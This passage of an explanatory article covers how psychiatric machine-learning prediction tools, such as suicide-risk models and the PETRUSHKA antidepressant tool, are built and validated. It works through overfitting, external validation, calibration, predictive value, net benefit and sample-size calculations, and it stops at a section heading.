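# Clinical validation of machine-learning prediction tools in psychiatry

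## What a psychiatric prediction tool is and what evidence it needs

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability or value of a clinical outcome, such as the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days or a depression score after eight weeks on a drug. Many recent models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases how the data relate to the outcome. A prediction tool is the model together with the software, threshold and advice through which clinicians use it. Researchers hope that such tools will reduce the trial and error psychiatrists still use to match patients with treatments, and will identify people in danger whom a busy service would otherwise miss.

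Some tools estimate the risk of an event. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, a model computes the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days whenever an adult registers for an inpatient, emergency or day-surgery visit. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) lists its inputs as age, sex, race, diagnoses, medication, earlier visits and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. The hospital already holds all of these, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. A calculator from South London estimates the risk of a first episode of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often with hallucinations or delusions, among people already in mental health care for something else. Ford, Stone and colleagues (2025) adapted it for the southeast coast of England in *Local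 adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator*. Their version combines age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis with 14 signs, such as insomnia, paranoia and cannabis use, that software extracts from clinicians' notes.

Other tools predict the response to a treatment. PETRUSHKA, a web application from the University of Oxford, ranks antidepressants for an individual with depression. It weighs the expected improvement, the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug, and the side effects the patient most wants to avoid (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025, *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*).

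A third use is to sort patients into learned subgroups, meaning groups that an algorithm finds in data. Given the symptom scores of several thousand people with depression, an algorithm might return one group who sleep and eat very little and another who sleep and eat a great deal. Researchers hope that such groups differ in the cause of their illness or in the treatment that suits them.

### How researchers build a model

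Building a model that predicts an outcome requires training data, which are records of past patients that include both the outcome and the predictors (facts available when the prediction has to be made). The Vanderbilt model was trained on the records of 3,250 people whose suicide attempts reviewers had confirmed by hand and 12,695 adults with no history of an attempt. The hand review mattered because, when the team checked 5,543 records against the older diagnostic codes, only 58% of the coded attempts were real. The team used a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions. Each tree splits patients by a series of yes-or-no questions.

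A regression model is easier to inspect. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, work through one for depression in pregnancy, using survey data on 5,372 women in 13 countries. The outcome is the score, from 0 to 30, on the Edinburgh depression questionnaire. From more than 83 variables, they kept 15 that a midwife could know at the start of a pregnancy. They left out the most informative variable, an anxiety questionnaire, because the women had answered it at the same time as the depression one. It could help detect current depression, but a forecast cannot use information that is not available until the outcome is measured.

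The model then has the form

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₅x₁₅

where each x is a predictor and each b the number of points it adds. Costa and colleagues estimated the b's with a method called LASSO, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(|b₁| + … + |b₁₅|). The larger λ is, the more of the b's shrink to exactly zero, and their predictors drop out. Nine of the 15 survived. A history of mental health problems added 2.89 points, while ten more years of age took off 0.3. The survey questioned each woman only once, so the example teaches the method and gives no real measure of how well the model would forecast.

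The penalty is meant to limit overfitting, which means learning chance features of one dataset that do not recur in new patients. With enough predictors, a model can fit almost any set of past patients well. Internal validation checks for overfitting using data from the same sample. In ten-fold cross-validation, for instance, researchers build the model on nine tenths of the patients, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has served as the test. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another study, place, setting or later period. Mansmann and Ön (2025) write in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that internal validation addresses reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation addresses whether the model works for other patients and is useful.

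Costa and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the pregnancy data. A random split of the women gave a typical error of 5.31 to 5.40 points, depending on the modelling method. When they built the models on women in Western and Central Europe and tested them on women in South America, Israel and Turkey, the error rose to 5.49 to 5.60 points. The rise was small, but larger than the difference between modelling methods.

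Subgroups learned by an algorithm need a different kind of check, because the training data contain no correct grouping to compare them with. Most clustering algorithms will divide patients into groups whether or not distinct groups exist.

### What makes psychiatry hard

Clinicians diagnose depression or schizophrenia from what patients report and how they behave. No routine blood test or scan can confirm either diagnosis, and two people with the same diagnosis may share few symptoms. Prediction tools mostly rely on the same kind of information. PETRUSHKA, for example, uses age, body mass index, symptom scores, other illnesses and past treatment, but no direct measure of whatever is going wrong in the brain.

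Outcomes are usually scores on rating scales, and the scales differ. Most of the antidepressant trials behind PETRUSHKA used the Hamilton scale, which a clinician completes, while English general practices record the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Ostinelli and colleagues had to convert scores from one scale to the other before they could combine the data. Cut-offs also vary between countries and languages, so a patient who counts as depressed in one dataset may not in another. On the Edinburgh scale, a threshold of 13 identifies the most severe cases, while a threshold of 10 or 11 identifies more women with depression but leads to more unnecessary referrals.

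Symptoms also change on their own. People often enter studies when they feel worst, and some would have improved on any treatment or none. *Precision psychiatry*, a review of ten challenges in the field, names placebo effects and patients not taking their prescribed treatment as further influences on outcomes. A model trained on such data learns to predict the combined result of all these influences and the treatment's own effect.

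Gaps in patient records depend on how a service's staff record information. In the trust that Ford and colleagues studied, only 39,771 of 430,746 patients had a psychiatric diagnosis in the coded fields, because staff generally filled in those fields only when a patient was admitted to hospital. A model that relied on the codes would have learned mainly about inpatients.

The events that matter most are rare. Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, followed 61,684 Swedish patients with bipolar disorder for a year after a clinical contact, and 357 of them (0.6%) died by suicide. A rule that classified all of these patients as safe would have been right 99.4% of the time but missed every suicide. Even a good model raises many false alarms when the event is this rare. In the highest-risk group at Vanderbilt, clinicians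 would have had to screen 271 patients to find one who attempted suicide within 30 days.

### Doing well, and doing better on one treatment than another

A model that predicts who will recover on a drug does not show who should take it. Suppose a model expects a man to finish eight weeks of sertraline, a common antidepressant, with a depression score of 16, which is poor. If he would also score 16 on mirtazapine, another antidepressant, the scores give his doctor no reason to prefer either drug. If he would score 11 on mirtazapine, they favor mirtazapine. Write m(x, t) for the expected score of a patient with characteristics x on treatment t. The model estimates m(x, sertraline), but the choice of drug depends on the difference m(x, sertraline) − m(x, mirtazapine). A characteristic can greatly change the expected score on sertraline without changing this difference. Long illness, for example,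 may worsen the expected score on every drug equally.

Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, call models of how patients will fare "prognostic" and models of response to a particular treatment "predictive". By these definitions, many models of "treatment response" are prognostic, because they are built on data from patients who all took the same drug.

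The difference between a patient's outcomes on two drugs is also harder to estimate. A patient takes one drug at a time, so researchers can't observe the difference for an individual and have to infer it by comparing groups. Comparisons based on routine records are biased because doctors choose drugs to suit the patient. If they give a sedating drug to people who sleep badly, comparing outcomes between drugs partly compares bad sleepers with good ones. Randomised trials remove that bias, but their participants are less like ordinary patients.

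PETRUSHKA's designers used the records of 187,757 English patients taking fluoxetine to build a model that predicts a patient's depression score after eight weeks on that drug. They used 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants to estimate how much better or worse each other antidepressant does than fluoxetine, given the patient's characteristics at the outset. The prediction for any drug is the predicted fluoxetine score plus the estimated difference.

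The method is coarser for stopping treatment and for side effects, because it compares each drug with a reference drug using a single odds ratio for all patients. For example, a hypothetical drug might have an odds ratio of 0.8 for stopping treatment, compared with fluoxetine. A patient with a 20% chance of stopping fluoxetine has odds of 0.25, which would fall to 0.2 on the hypothetical drug, or a 17% chance. For a patient with a 50% chance of stopping fluoxetine, the chance would fall to 44%. The second patient benefits more, but on each of these outcomes the drugs rank in the same order for every patient. Much of the personalization therefore has to come from the symptom predictions and from the weight each patient gives to each side effect.

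The same logic applies to psychotherapy. *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection* is a protocol that describes a plan to pool individual trial records and predict the relative effects of antidepressants and four kinds of psychotherapy.

### The sequence of evidence

Each step between a dataset and routine care can expose an error that the steps before it leave hidden.

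| Step | What researchers do | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Choose predictors and an outcome, and fit the model | Predictors that clinics lack, or that staff record only after the outcome |
| Internal validation | Test on data from the same sample | Overfitting |
| External validation | Test the unchanged model on patients from elsewhere or later | Reliance on the habits or patients of one place |
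| Silent running | Compute scores on live records and hide them from clinicians | Missing or late data; probabilities that do not match local rates |
| Impact trial | Compare care with and without the tool | Accurate predictions that improve no decision or outcome |
| Implementation study | Observe the tool in routine care | A tool that clinicians ignore, misread or have no time for |
| Monitoring | Keep comparing predictions with outcomes | Drift: patients, care or records change and accuracy falls |

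Imagine a team that uses data from a finished trial of sertraline, with 400 participants and 80 facts about each, to build a model that predicts who recovers within eight weeks. On those same 400 people, its AUC is 0.88. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing. Cross-validation gives an AUC of 0.70, so much of the apparent accuracy was overfitting, but some signal remains. In clinics in another country, the AUC is 0.56, because the model relied on employment, which was associated with quick access to therapy only in the first country. The team rebuilds the model on data from several countries, and its AUC in a new country is 0.68.

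Suppose a hospital now runs the model without showing anyone the scores. The model produces no score for a third of patients, because their doctors enter the symptom questionnaire after writing the prescription. Researchers could not have found this problem in a research dataset, because the questionnaire is already in the file by the time they extract the data.

In Vanderbilt's silent run, from June 2019 to April 2020, the AUC fell from 0.9 in development to 0.797 on live records of 77,973 patients. In the psychiatric part of the hospital it was 0.544, barely better than chance, though based on few suicide attempts. The predicted probabilities were also wrong, because people who had attempted suicide made up a fifth of the training data but about 0.1% of live patients. Walsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities using outcomes from the first five months, and the adjusted probabilities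 fit outcomes acceptably over the next five. Hiding the scores from clinicians also avoids counting correct warnings as false alarms, which happens when clinicians act on a warning and prevent an attempt.

The imagined hospital moves the questionnaire to the waiting room and runs a trial. When the model predicts a low chance of recovery, doctors prescribe a drug other than sertraline. Patients in the two arms recover at the same rate. The model had correctly identified patients with long illnesses and little support, but they did just as badly on the other drug. Its makers had used a prognostic model, which predicts who is likely to recover, to choose between treatments, which requires predicting who will do better on one drug than another.

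*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool for personalising antidepressant treatment. At eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) presented this as the first demonstration that a mental health prediction tool works. However, the trial was not blind, and it tested the whole tool, including a structured conversation about side effects that usual care did not provide. The trial is therefore good evidence for using PETRUSHKA with patients like those in the trial, but weaker evidence that the predictions themselves made the difference.

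In practice the steps overlap and teams take them out of order, which does little harm as long as someone eventually makes each check. *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to test PETRUSHKA's models before any trial on data held back from, for example, one region. Ostinelli and colleagues' performance figure for the symptom model, an average error of 4.56 points, comes from internal cross-validation. The Vanderbilt group first ran its model silently, then tested a civilian suicide model in US Navy primary care, as reported in *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model* (Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues, 2023). *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial of decision support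 that followed.

Suppose the imagined team now adds randomised comparisons between drugs, and a second trial succeeds. In that trial, research nurses opened the software for the doctors. An implementation study then shows that in ordinary clinics, hardly anyone opens it. Few psychiatric models get far enough to fail in this way. According to the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, clinics use very few of the suicide models that researchers have published.

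A prediction tool still needs monitoring after it enters routine use. If clinics start sending milder cases to an online therapy service, the patients who remain will recover less often than the model predicts, even though the model itself has not changed. Yu and colleagues rebuilt OxMIS, an Oxford suicide-risk model for people with severe mental illness, with data on patients from 2011 to 2020, partly because the mix of patients, diagnostic coding, treatment and the underlying suicide rate can all change after a model is finished.

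## Measuring accuracy, calibration and usefulness, and the sample each needs

A model can look excellent on one measure and useless on another, especially when the outcome is rare. Suppose a hypothetical tool estimates each patient's chance of a suicide attempt over the next few months and flags anyone whose estimate is 2% or higher. A health system runs it on 100,000 patients, of whom 500 (0.5%) go on to attempt suicide.

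| | Attempted suicide | Did not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 4,975 | 5,225 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 94,525 | 94,775 |
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The 250 flagged patients who made an attempt are true positives (TP), and the 4,975 flagged patients who did not are false positives (FP). The 250 patients the tool missed are false negatives (FN), and the other 94,525 are true negatives (TN).

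### Sorting and ranking patients

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, TP/(TP + FN), here 250/500, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the tool does not flag, TN/(TN + FP), here 95%. Each uses only one column of the table, so either is easy to maximise at the other's expense. Flagging every patient gives 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, and flagging none does the reverse.

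Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 72.5%. Unlike plain accuracy, it does not give a high score to a model that calls every patient safe. But it counts a one-point gain in sensitivity the same as a one-point gain in specificity, regardless of how many patients each affects. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50% also has a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, but in this health system it would flag 50,225 people instead of 5,225. Which tool is better depends on what the clinic does with a flagged patient, and balanced accuracy does not take that into account.

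All three measures change with the cut-off, but the AUC does not. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every cut-off. It equals the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen attempter above a randomly chosen other patient, so an AUC of 0.88 for the imagined tool would mean that it ranks the attempter higher in 88% of the 49.75 million possible pairs.

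Much of the AUC comes from cut-offs that no clinic would choose, such as one that flags half of all patients. The AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a model for aggressive prostate cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told that his risk was 4% and would probably decline the biopsy he needs.

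### Calibration

The simplest check on the size of the predictions is the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E). The expected number is the sum of the predicted probabilities. The model predicts too many events if the ratio is below 1 and too few if it is above 1.

OxSATS, an Oxford tool built on Swedish registers, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after an episode of self-harm. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, applied it to 16,130 people who came to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. It ranked them reasonably well, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC that allows for the timing of events) of 0.73. But it predicted about 186 suicides and 106 occurred, so O/E was 0.57. Suicide was rarer in the English sample than in the Swedish one. The hospital data also lacked one predictor,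 current psychiatric medication, so the researchers used the Swedish average. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's formula to local outcomes, can correct this kind of error once it has been measured.

O/E can equal 1 while the model is badly wrong for many patients, because too many predicted events at one end can cancel out too few at the other. Researchers therefore also fit a line that relates actual to predicted risk on the log-odds scale, where logit(r) = ln(r/(1 − r)):

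logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration slope is β, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, which is usually a sign of overfitting. The calibration intercept is α when the slope is held at 1, and its ideal value is 0. It measures how far all the predictions need to move up or down together. For rare outcomes it is roughly the logarithm of O/E, so the OxSATS ratio of 0.57 corresponds to an intercept of about −0.56.

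The calibration slope can be poor even when O/E is perfect. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) consider a model that predicts the failure of artificial heart valves, which 1.8% of patients have. In one scenario, they set the slope β at 0.8 and the intercept α at −0.6, which keeps the overall rate at 1.8%. With these values, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of 35%, and one with a predicted risk of 0.2% has an actual risk of nearly 0.4%.

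The O/E ratio and calibration slope together are still a weak test of calibration. Both can equal 1 while the model's predictions are wrong across a range of intermediate risks, which may include the clinic's cut-off. Riley and colleagues recommend also plotting a smoothed curve of observed against predicted risk.

Suicide researchers have seldom assessed calibration. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that researchers had assessed it for 15 of 167 models during development and in 9 of 29 external validations. For 41 models, developers had also raised the share of patients with the outcome in the training data by duplicating those patients or discarding others. This helps some algorithms learn from rare cases but inflates the predicted probabilities, which developers corrected for only one of the 41 models.

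### Why most flags for a rare outcome are wrong

A clinician looking at a flagged patient wants to know how likely the event is given the flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) gives the average probability for the flagged group. It is TP/(TP + FP), here 250/5,225, or 4.8%, so about 95 of every 100 flagged patients will not attempt suicide in the period.

A flag multiplies the odds of the event by its likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity/(1 − specificity), here 0.50/0.05 = 10. Before the flag, the odds are 0.5 to 99.5, or about 0.005. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of about 0.05, so the flag raises the estimated risk almost tenfold, from 0.5% to 4.8%.

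If 10% of the patients attempted suicide, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 53%. In a study that recruited equal numbers of people with and without an attempt, the PPV would be 91%. A PPV therefore means little without the outcome rate and the follow-up period. It also doesn't measure how many cases the tool missed, so a tool that flagged only one patient, correctly, would have a PPV of 100% however many others it missed.

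Among unflagged patients, 99.7% make no attempt, which is only slightly higher than the 99.5% among all patients.

### Net benefit and the choice of threshold

Discrimination and calibration describe the predictions, and neither of them includes the consequences of acting on those predictions. Net benefit does, by way of a threshold t, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

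Here n is the number of patients, and t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which sets the weight given to each false alarm. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

With a threshold of 2%, the odds are 1 to 49. The health system has judged that missing one person who will attempt suicide is as bad as intervening needlessly with 49 people who will not. The imagined tool's net benefit is then

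0.0025 − 0.04975 × 1/49 ≈ 0.0015

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0. Flagging everybody gives 0.005 − 0.995 × 1/49, or about −0.015, because the harm of intervening with 99,500 people who did not need it outweighs the benefit of reaching all 500 who did. The tool's net benefit of 0.0015 is the same as that of finding about 150 of the 500 with no false alarms.

Rearranging the formula gives two conditions. Acting on the flags is better than doing nothing if the event rate among flagged patients, the PPV, is above the threshold. It is better than intervening with everyone if the rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. For the imagined tool those rates are 4.8% and 0.26%, so its flags are useful for any response whose threshold lies between them. That might include a friendly phone call but not compulsory admission to hospital, since few people would accept detaining 49 patients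 needlessly to reach one. At a threshold of 10%, the same flags have a net benefit of −0.003, which is worse than having no tool.

The threshold must also account for how well the intervention works, the assumption readers most easily overlook. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It breaks even at a 10% risk, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, it would break even at 5%. Similarly, if a suicide-prevention programme averts one attempt in five, a threshold of 2% implies that its cost and harm to each participant are 0.4% of the harm of an attempt. If the programme prevents nothing, no threshold justifies it. The net benefit formula does not account for this, because it counts every flagged attempter as a gain.

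People disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit across a range of thresholds beside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide*, a study of people prescribed opioid substitutes such as methadone, contains one for self-harm or suicide within 30 days. The model did no better than screening everybody at thresholds up to 0.06%, but it did better above that. At 0.15%, it identified 69% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Thresholds this low make sense only if screening places almost no burden on the patient.

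Net benefit also leaves out the burden of running the tool. If a model needs a long interview or a brain scan, a small gain may not be worth the trouble. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to test to find a single true case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit.

### How many patients a validation needs

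In a small study, estimates of any of these measures can be far from the true values. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They made the model perfectly calibrated and gave each validation 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the simulated studies.

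Their remedy is to decide how precise each estimate must be and then calculate how many patients that requires. For O/E, let p be the outcome rate and n the number of patients.

1. The observed number of events, O, varies from sample to sample with variance np(1 − p), as in a series of n coin tosses with probability p.
2. Treat the expected number E as fixed, so that all the uncertainty in ln(O/E) comes from ln(O).
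3. A small relative change in O changes ln(O) by about the same amount. The standard error (SE) of ln(O) is therefore the standard deviation of O divided by its mean: √(np(1 − p))/(np) = √((1 − p)/(np)).
4. Square both sides and solve for n:

n = (1 − p)/(p × SE²)

Riley and colleagues use an SE of 0.051 as an example of high precision. The 95% confidence interval then extends 1.96 × 0.051, or 0.1, on either side of the estimate on the log scale, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.905 to 1.105 if the true ratio is 1. The formula gives a sample size of about 900 patients at an outcome rate of 30% and about 76,500 at 0.5%. The number of events, np, differs much less, from about 270 to about 380, because it equals (1 − p)/SE². A validation study of a rare outcome therefore needs a very large sample to observe enough events.

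Riley and colleagues warn that this precision may be stricter than necessary when outcomes are rare. For the heart valves, they accept an interval for O/E from 0.62 to 1.62, which requires only 909 patients and 16 events, because even an O/E of 1.62 would put the observed rate only 1.1 percentage points above the expected 1.8%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the threshold. If the suicide tool underestimated risk by a factor of 1.62, patients with a true risk as high as 3.2% would fall below its 2% cut-off.

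The other measures have criteria of their own. For the AUC, Riley and colleagues use a formula for the standard error that makes no assumption about the distribution of predictions:

SE² = AUC(1 − AUC) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − AUC)/(2 − AUC) + AUC/(1 + AUC))] / (n²p(1 − p))

In 2021 they wrote that the formula could not be solved for the sample size, n, and used software to search for the value. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows that the formula can be solved for n, because it is a quadratic equation in n.

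For the calibration slope, their criterion simplifies to

n = 1/(SE² × W × V)

where W is the average of r(1 − r) over patients, r is the predicted risk, and V is the variance of the predicted log-odds, with each patient weighted by r(1 − r). The more the predictions vary between patients, the easier it is to estimate the slope. This makes the criterion awkward, because researchers have to guess how widely the predictions will vary in a population they have not yet studied. In the heart-valve example, a rough reading of a published histogram gave 4,555 patients and a more careful one gave 9,835. Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study when there is nothing to base the guess on.

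For net benefit, researchers first divide by p, which gives a standardised value with a maximum of 1. The criterion is

n = [Se(1 − Se)/p + w²Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − p) + w²(1 − Sp)²/(p(1 − p))] / SE²

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and w = ((1 − p)/p) × (t/(1 − t)). Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add criteria for measures that depend on a cut-off. For sensitivity, n = Se(1 − Se)/(SE² × p).

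The formulas give the figures below for the imagined suicide tool, assuming it is well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.88. The figure for the slope also assumes that the predicted log-odds follow bell curves of equal width among attempters and others, an assumption Riley and colleagues regard as a last resort.

| Measure | 95% interval wanted | Patients | Attempts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.905 to 1.105 | 76,500 | 383 |
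| Calibration slope | 0.9 to 1.1 | 33,000 | 165 |
| AUC | 0.83 to 0.93 | 9,400 | 47 |
| Standardised net benefit at 2% | 0.20 to 0.40 | 22,700 | 114 |
| Sensitivity | 45% to 55% | 76,900 | 384 |

A study that needs all five should recruit the largest sample that any of them requires. A study with 10,000 patients could report a respectable AUC and still provide little evidence about whether the predicted probabilities are right.

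An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. For the imagined tool, 100 events means 20,000 patients. That is plenty for the AUC and would estimate O/E to within about 20%, but the interval for sensitivity would run from 40% to 60%. For the covid model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, 100 events means only 233 patients. Riley and colleagues calculated that it needed 949 patients and 408 events, mainly because of the calibration slope. The simulated calibration curves differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of their range with 233 patients, and by 5 to 15 with 949. The rule gives too few patients for some models and can give more than necessary for others, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed.

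*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of patients needed to estimate a model's performance precisely, and also the number needed to detect that it falls short of a target value. A modest sample can be enough to detect a large error. The Oxford validation of OxSATS had only 106 suicides, and its confidence interval for O/E ran from 0.47 to 0.69. Because the whole interval is below 1, the model overestimated risk in that sample, though by an uncertain amount.

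Adding patients makes the estimates more precise but does not raise a low PPV. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* makes this point about rare outcomes, which require very large studies and often yield predictions that look inadequate even then.

### What the pooled studies of suicide and self-harm found

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, found in a search up to April 2025, of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 events. The results differed greatly by study design. A case-control study compares people who had the event with selected people who did not, while a cohort study follows a whole group of patients.

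| Outcome and design | Studies | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPVs using the yearly rates in the cohort studies, 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm, because investigators choose the proportion of cases in a case-control study. The difference between 0.93 and 0.80 for self-harm is probably due largely to study design, since it is easier to distinguish patients who harmed themselves from selected controls than to identify them in an ordinary caseload. The cohort figures are more relevant to a clinic, but even these may be too high because the reviewers took the best-performing algorithm from each study. They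 judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

They then calculated the PPV of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, the top of the pooled range, in different populations. For suicide within a year, it would be 0.1% in the general population, 4.8% among people leaving a psychiatric hospital and 17% among people discharged after self-harm. For repeated self-harm in that last group, it would be 66%. But clinicians who have just discharged someone care more about the next few weeks than the next year, and rates are lower over shorter periods. About 6.5% of people leaving psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, and 2.1% within four weeks.

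Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older paper scales. For suicide, Carter, Milner and colleagues had earlier found a pooled PPV of 5.5% for the scales in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, close to the 6% for machine learning. Spittal and colleagues would instead offer every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs, help with the risk factors that can change, and aftercare that trials have shown to work.

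*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* is more hopeful about much the same literature, though no less critical of its methods. It rated every development study, and all but two of the 29 external validations, at high risk of bias, and found that 77% of the analyses had too few patients. The reviewers did not pool results across different models. They argued that pooling is appropriate only for repeated validations of the same model, and that a clinic would adopt one particular model, not the average of 53. They found that five models performed well in external validation, and that AUCs across all validations ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Their argument against pooling is the better one, since the best models may perform well even when the average is poor. However, five models out of 167 is few, and most of them were tested in American data.

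The finding that models miss more than half of cases partly reflects the choice of cut-off. When a study reported several cut-offs, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. A cut-off this high pushes specificity towards 95% and usually leaves sensitivity below 50%. A lower cut-off would miss fewer people but raise more false alarms.

### Whether a low predictive value matters

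*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a study of US veterans, rejects critics' argument that a PPV of 5% disqualifies a model. Any model for a rare event will have a low PPV unless it flags a very small group. A model should be judged by whether the benefit to the true positives exceeds the burden on everyone else, which is what net benefit measures.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, estimated how accurate a model must be before it is worth paying for in the United States. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* gives their results for a specificity of 95%. Safety planning (a written plan for what to do in a crisis) with follow-up calls becomes cost-effective at a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts and 0.07% for deaths. Cognitive behavioural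 therapy costs more and needs a PPV of 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths. The imagined tool, with a PPV of 4.8% for attempts, exceeds both thresholds for attempts. The pooled cohort results for self-harm also exceed them, but Ross and colleagues modelled primary care patients, and many of the pooled studies followed psychiatric patients with higher rates.

*The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* reports a validation of OxMIS, the Oxford model for people with severe mental illness, in a sample of 16,387. A cut-off of 1% flagged 77 of the 139 people who died by suicide, with a PPV of 2%. Those counts give a net benefit of about 0.002 at a 1% threshold, compared with −0.0015 for flagging everyone. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis that found using OxMIS at that threshold in English specialist care could save money and slightly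 improve health. The developers of OxMIS prefer to show clinicians the probability without a high or low label, partly because most people labelled high risk would not die by suicide in the following year.

Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of models based on health records, argues that a low PPV rules out using the models to justify involuntary holds, but that they can still usefully guide help that carries little risk. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models* distinguishes predictions, which should be accurate, from the decisions that follow, which should be fair, and argues that critics often blame the predictions for failures in the decisions.

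That separation is harder to keep on a ward. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, a critique of current clinical practice, services may respond to a high-risk label by postponing trauma therapy, restricting the patient's movements or refusing access to parts of the mental health system, even though about 95% of people given that label will never die by suicide. A low-risk label can leave a patient with little or no follow-up. A calculation that assumes a flag leads only to a phone call and no flag leads to usual care omits both harms. Spittal and colleagues raise a similar objection to the economic models, because when sensitivity is below 50%, most of the people who will harm themselves don't receive the extra help.

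Much of the disagreement arises because each side has different patients in mind. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year. If the pooled cohort figures applied to them, the yearly risk would be about 64% for flagged patients and about 10% for unflagged ones. Any help worth giving at a 10% risk should therefore go to all of them, as Spittal and colleagues recommend, and using a model to choose would only exclude people who need it. In a population of 100,000 patients of whom 0.5% will attempt suicide, no service can follow up everyone, and unflagged patients have a risk of about 0.26%. In that population, a flag that prompts a call or a conversation can do more good than harm, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated and the contact helps.

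## Why accuracy falls outside the data a model was built on

Most models do worse on new patients than on the patients whose data they were built on. In *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found 49 psychiatric models with a published AUC for both the original sample and an independent one, and 38 of them had a lower AUC in the independent sample. Overfitting causes some of this fall, and differences between services cause the rest. Tests within the original sample cannot show the effect of those differences.

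### How cross-validation works and how it misleads

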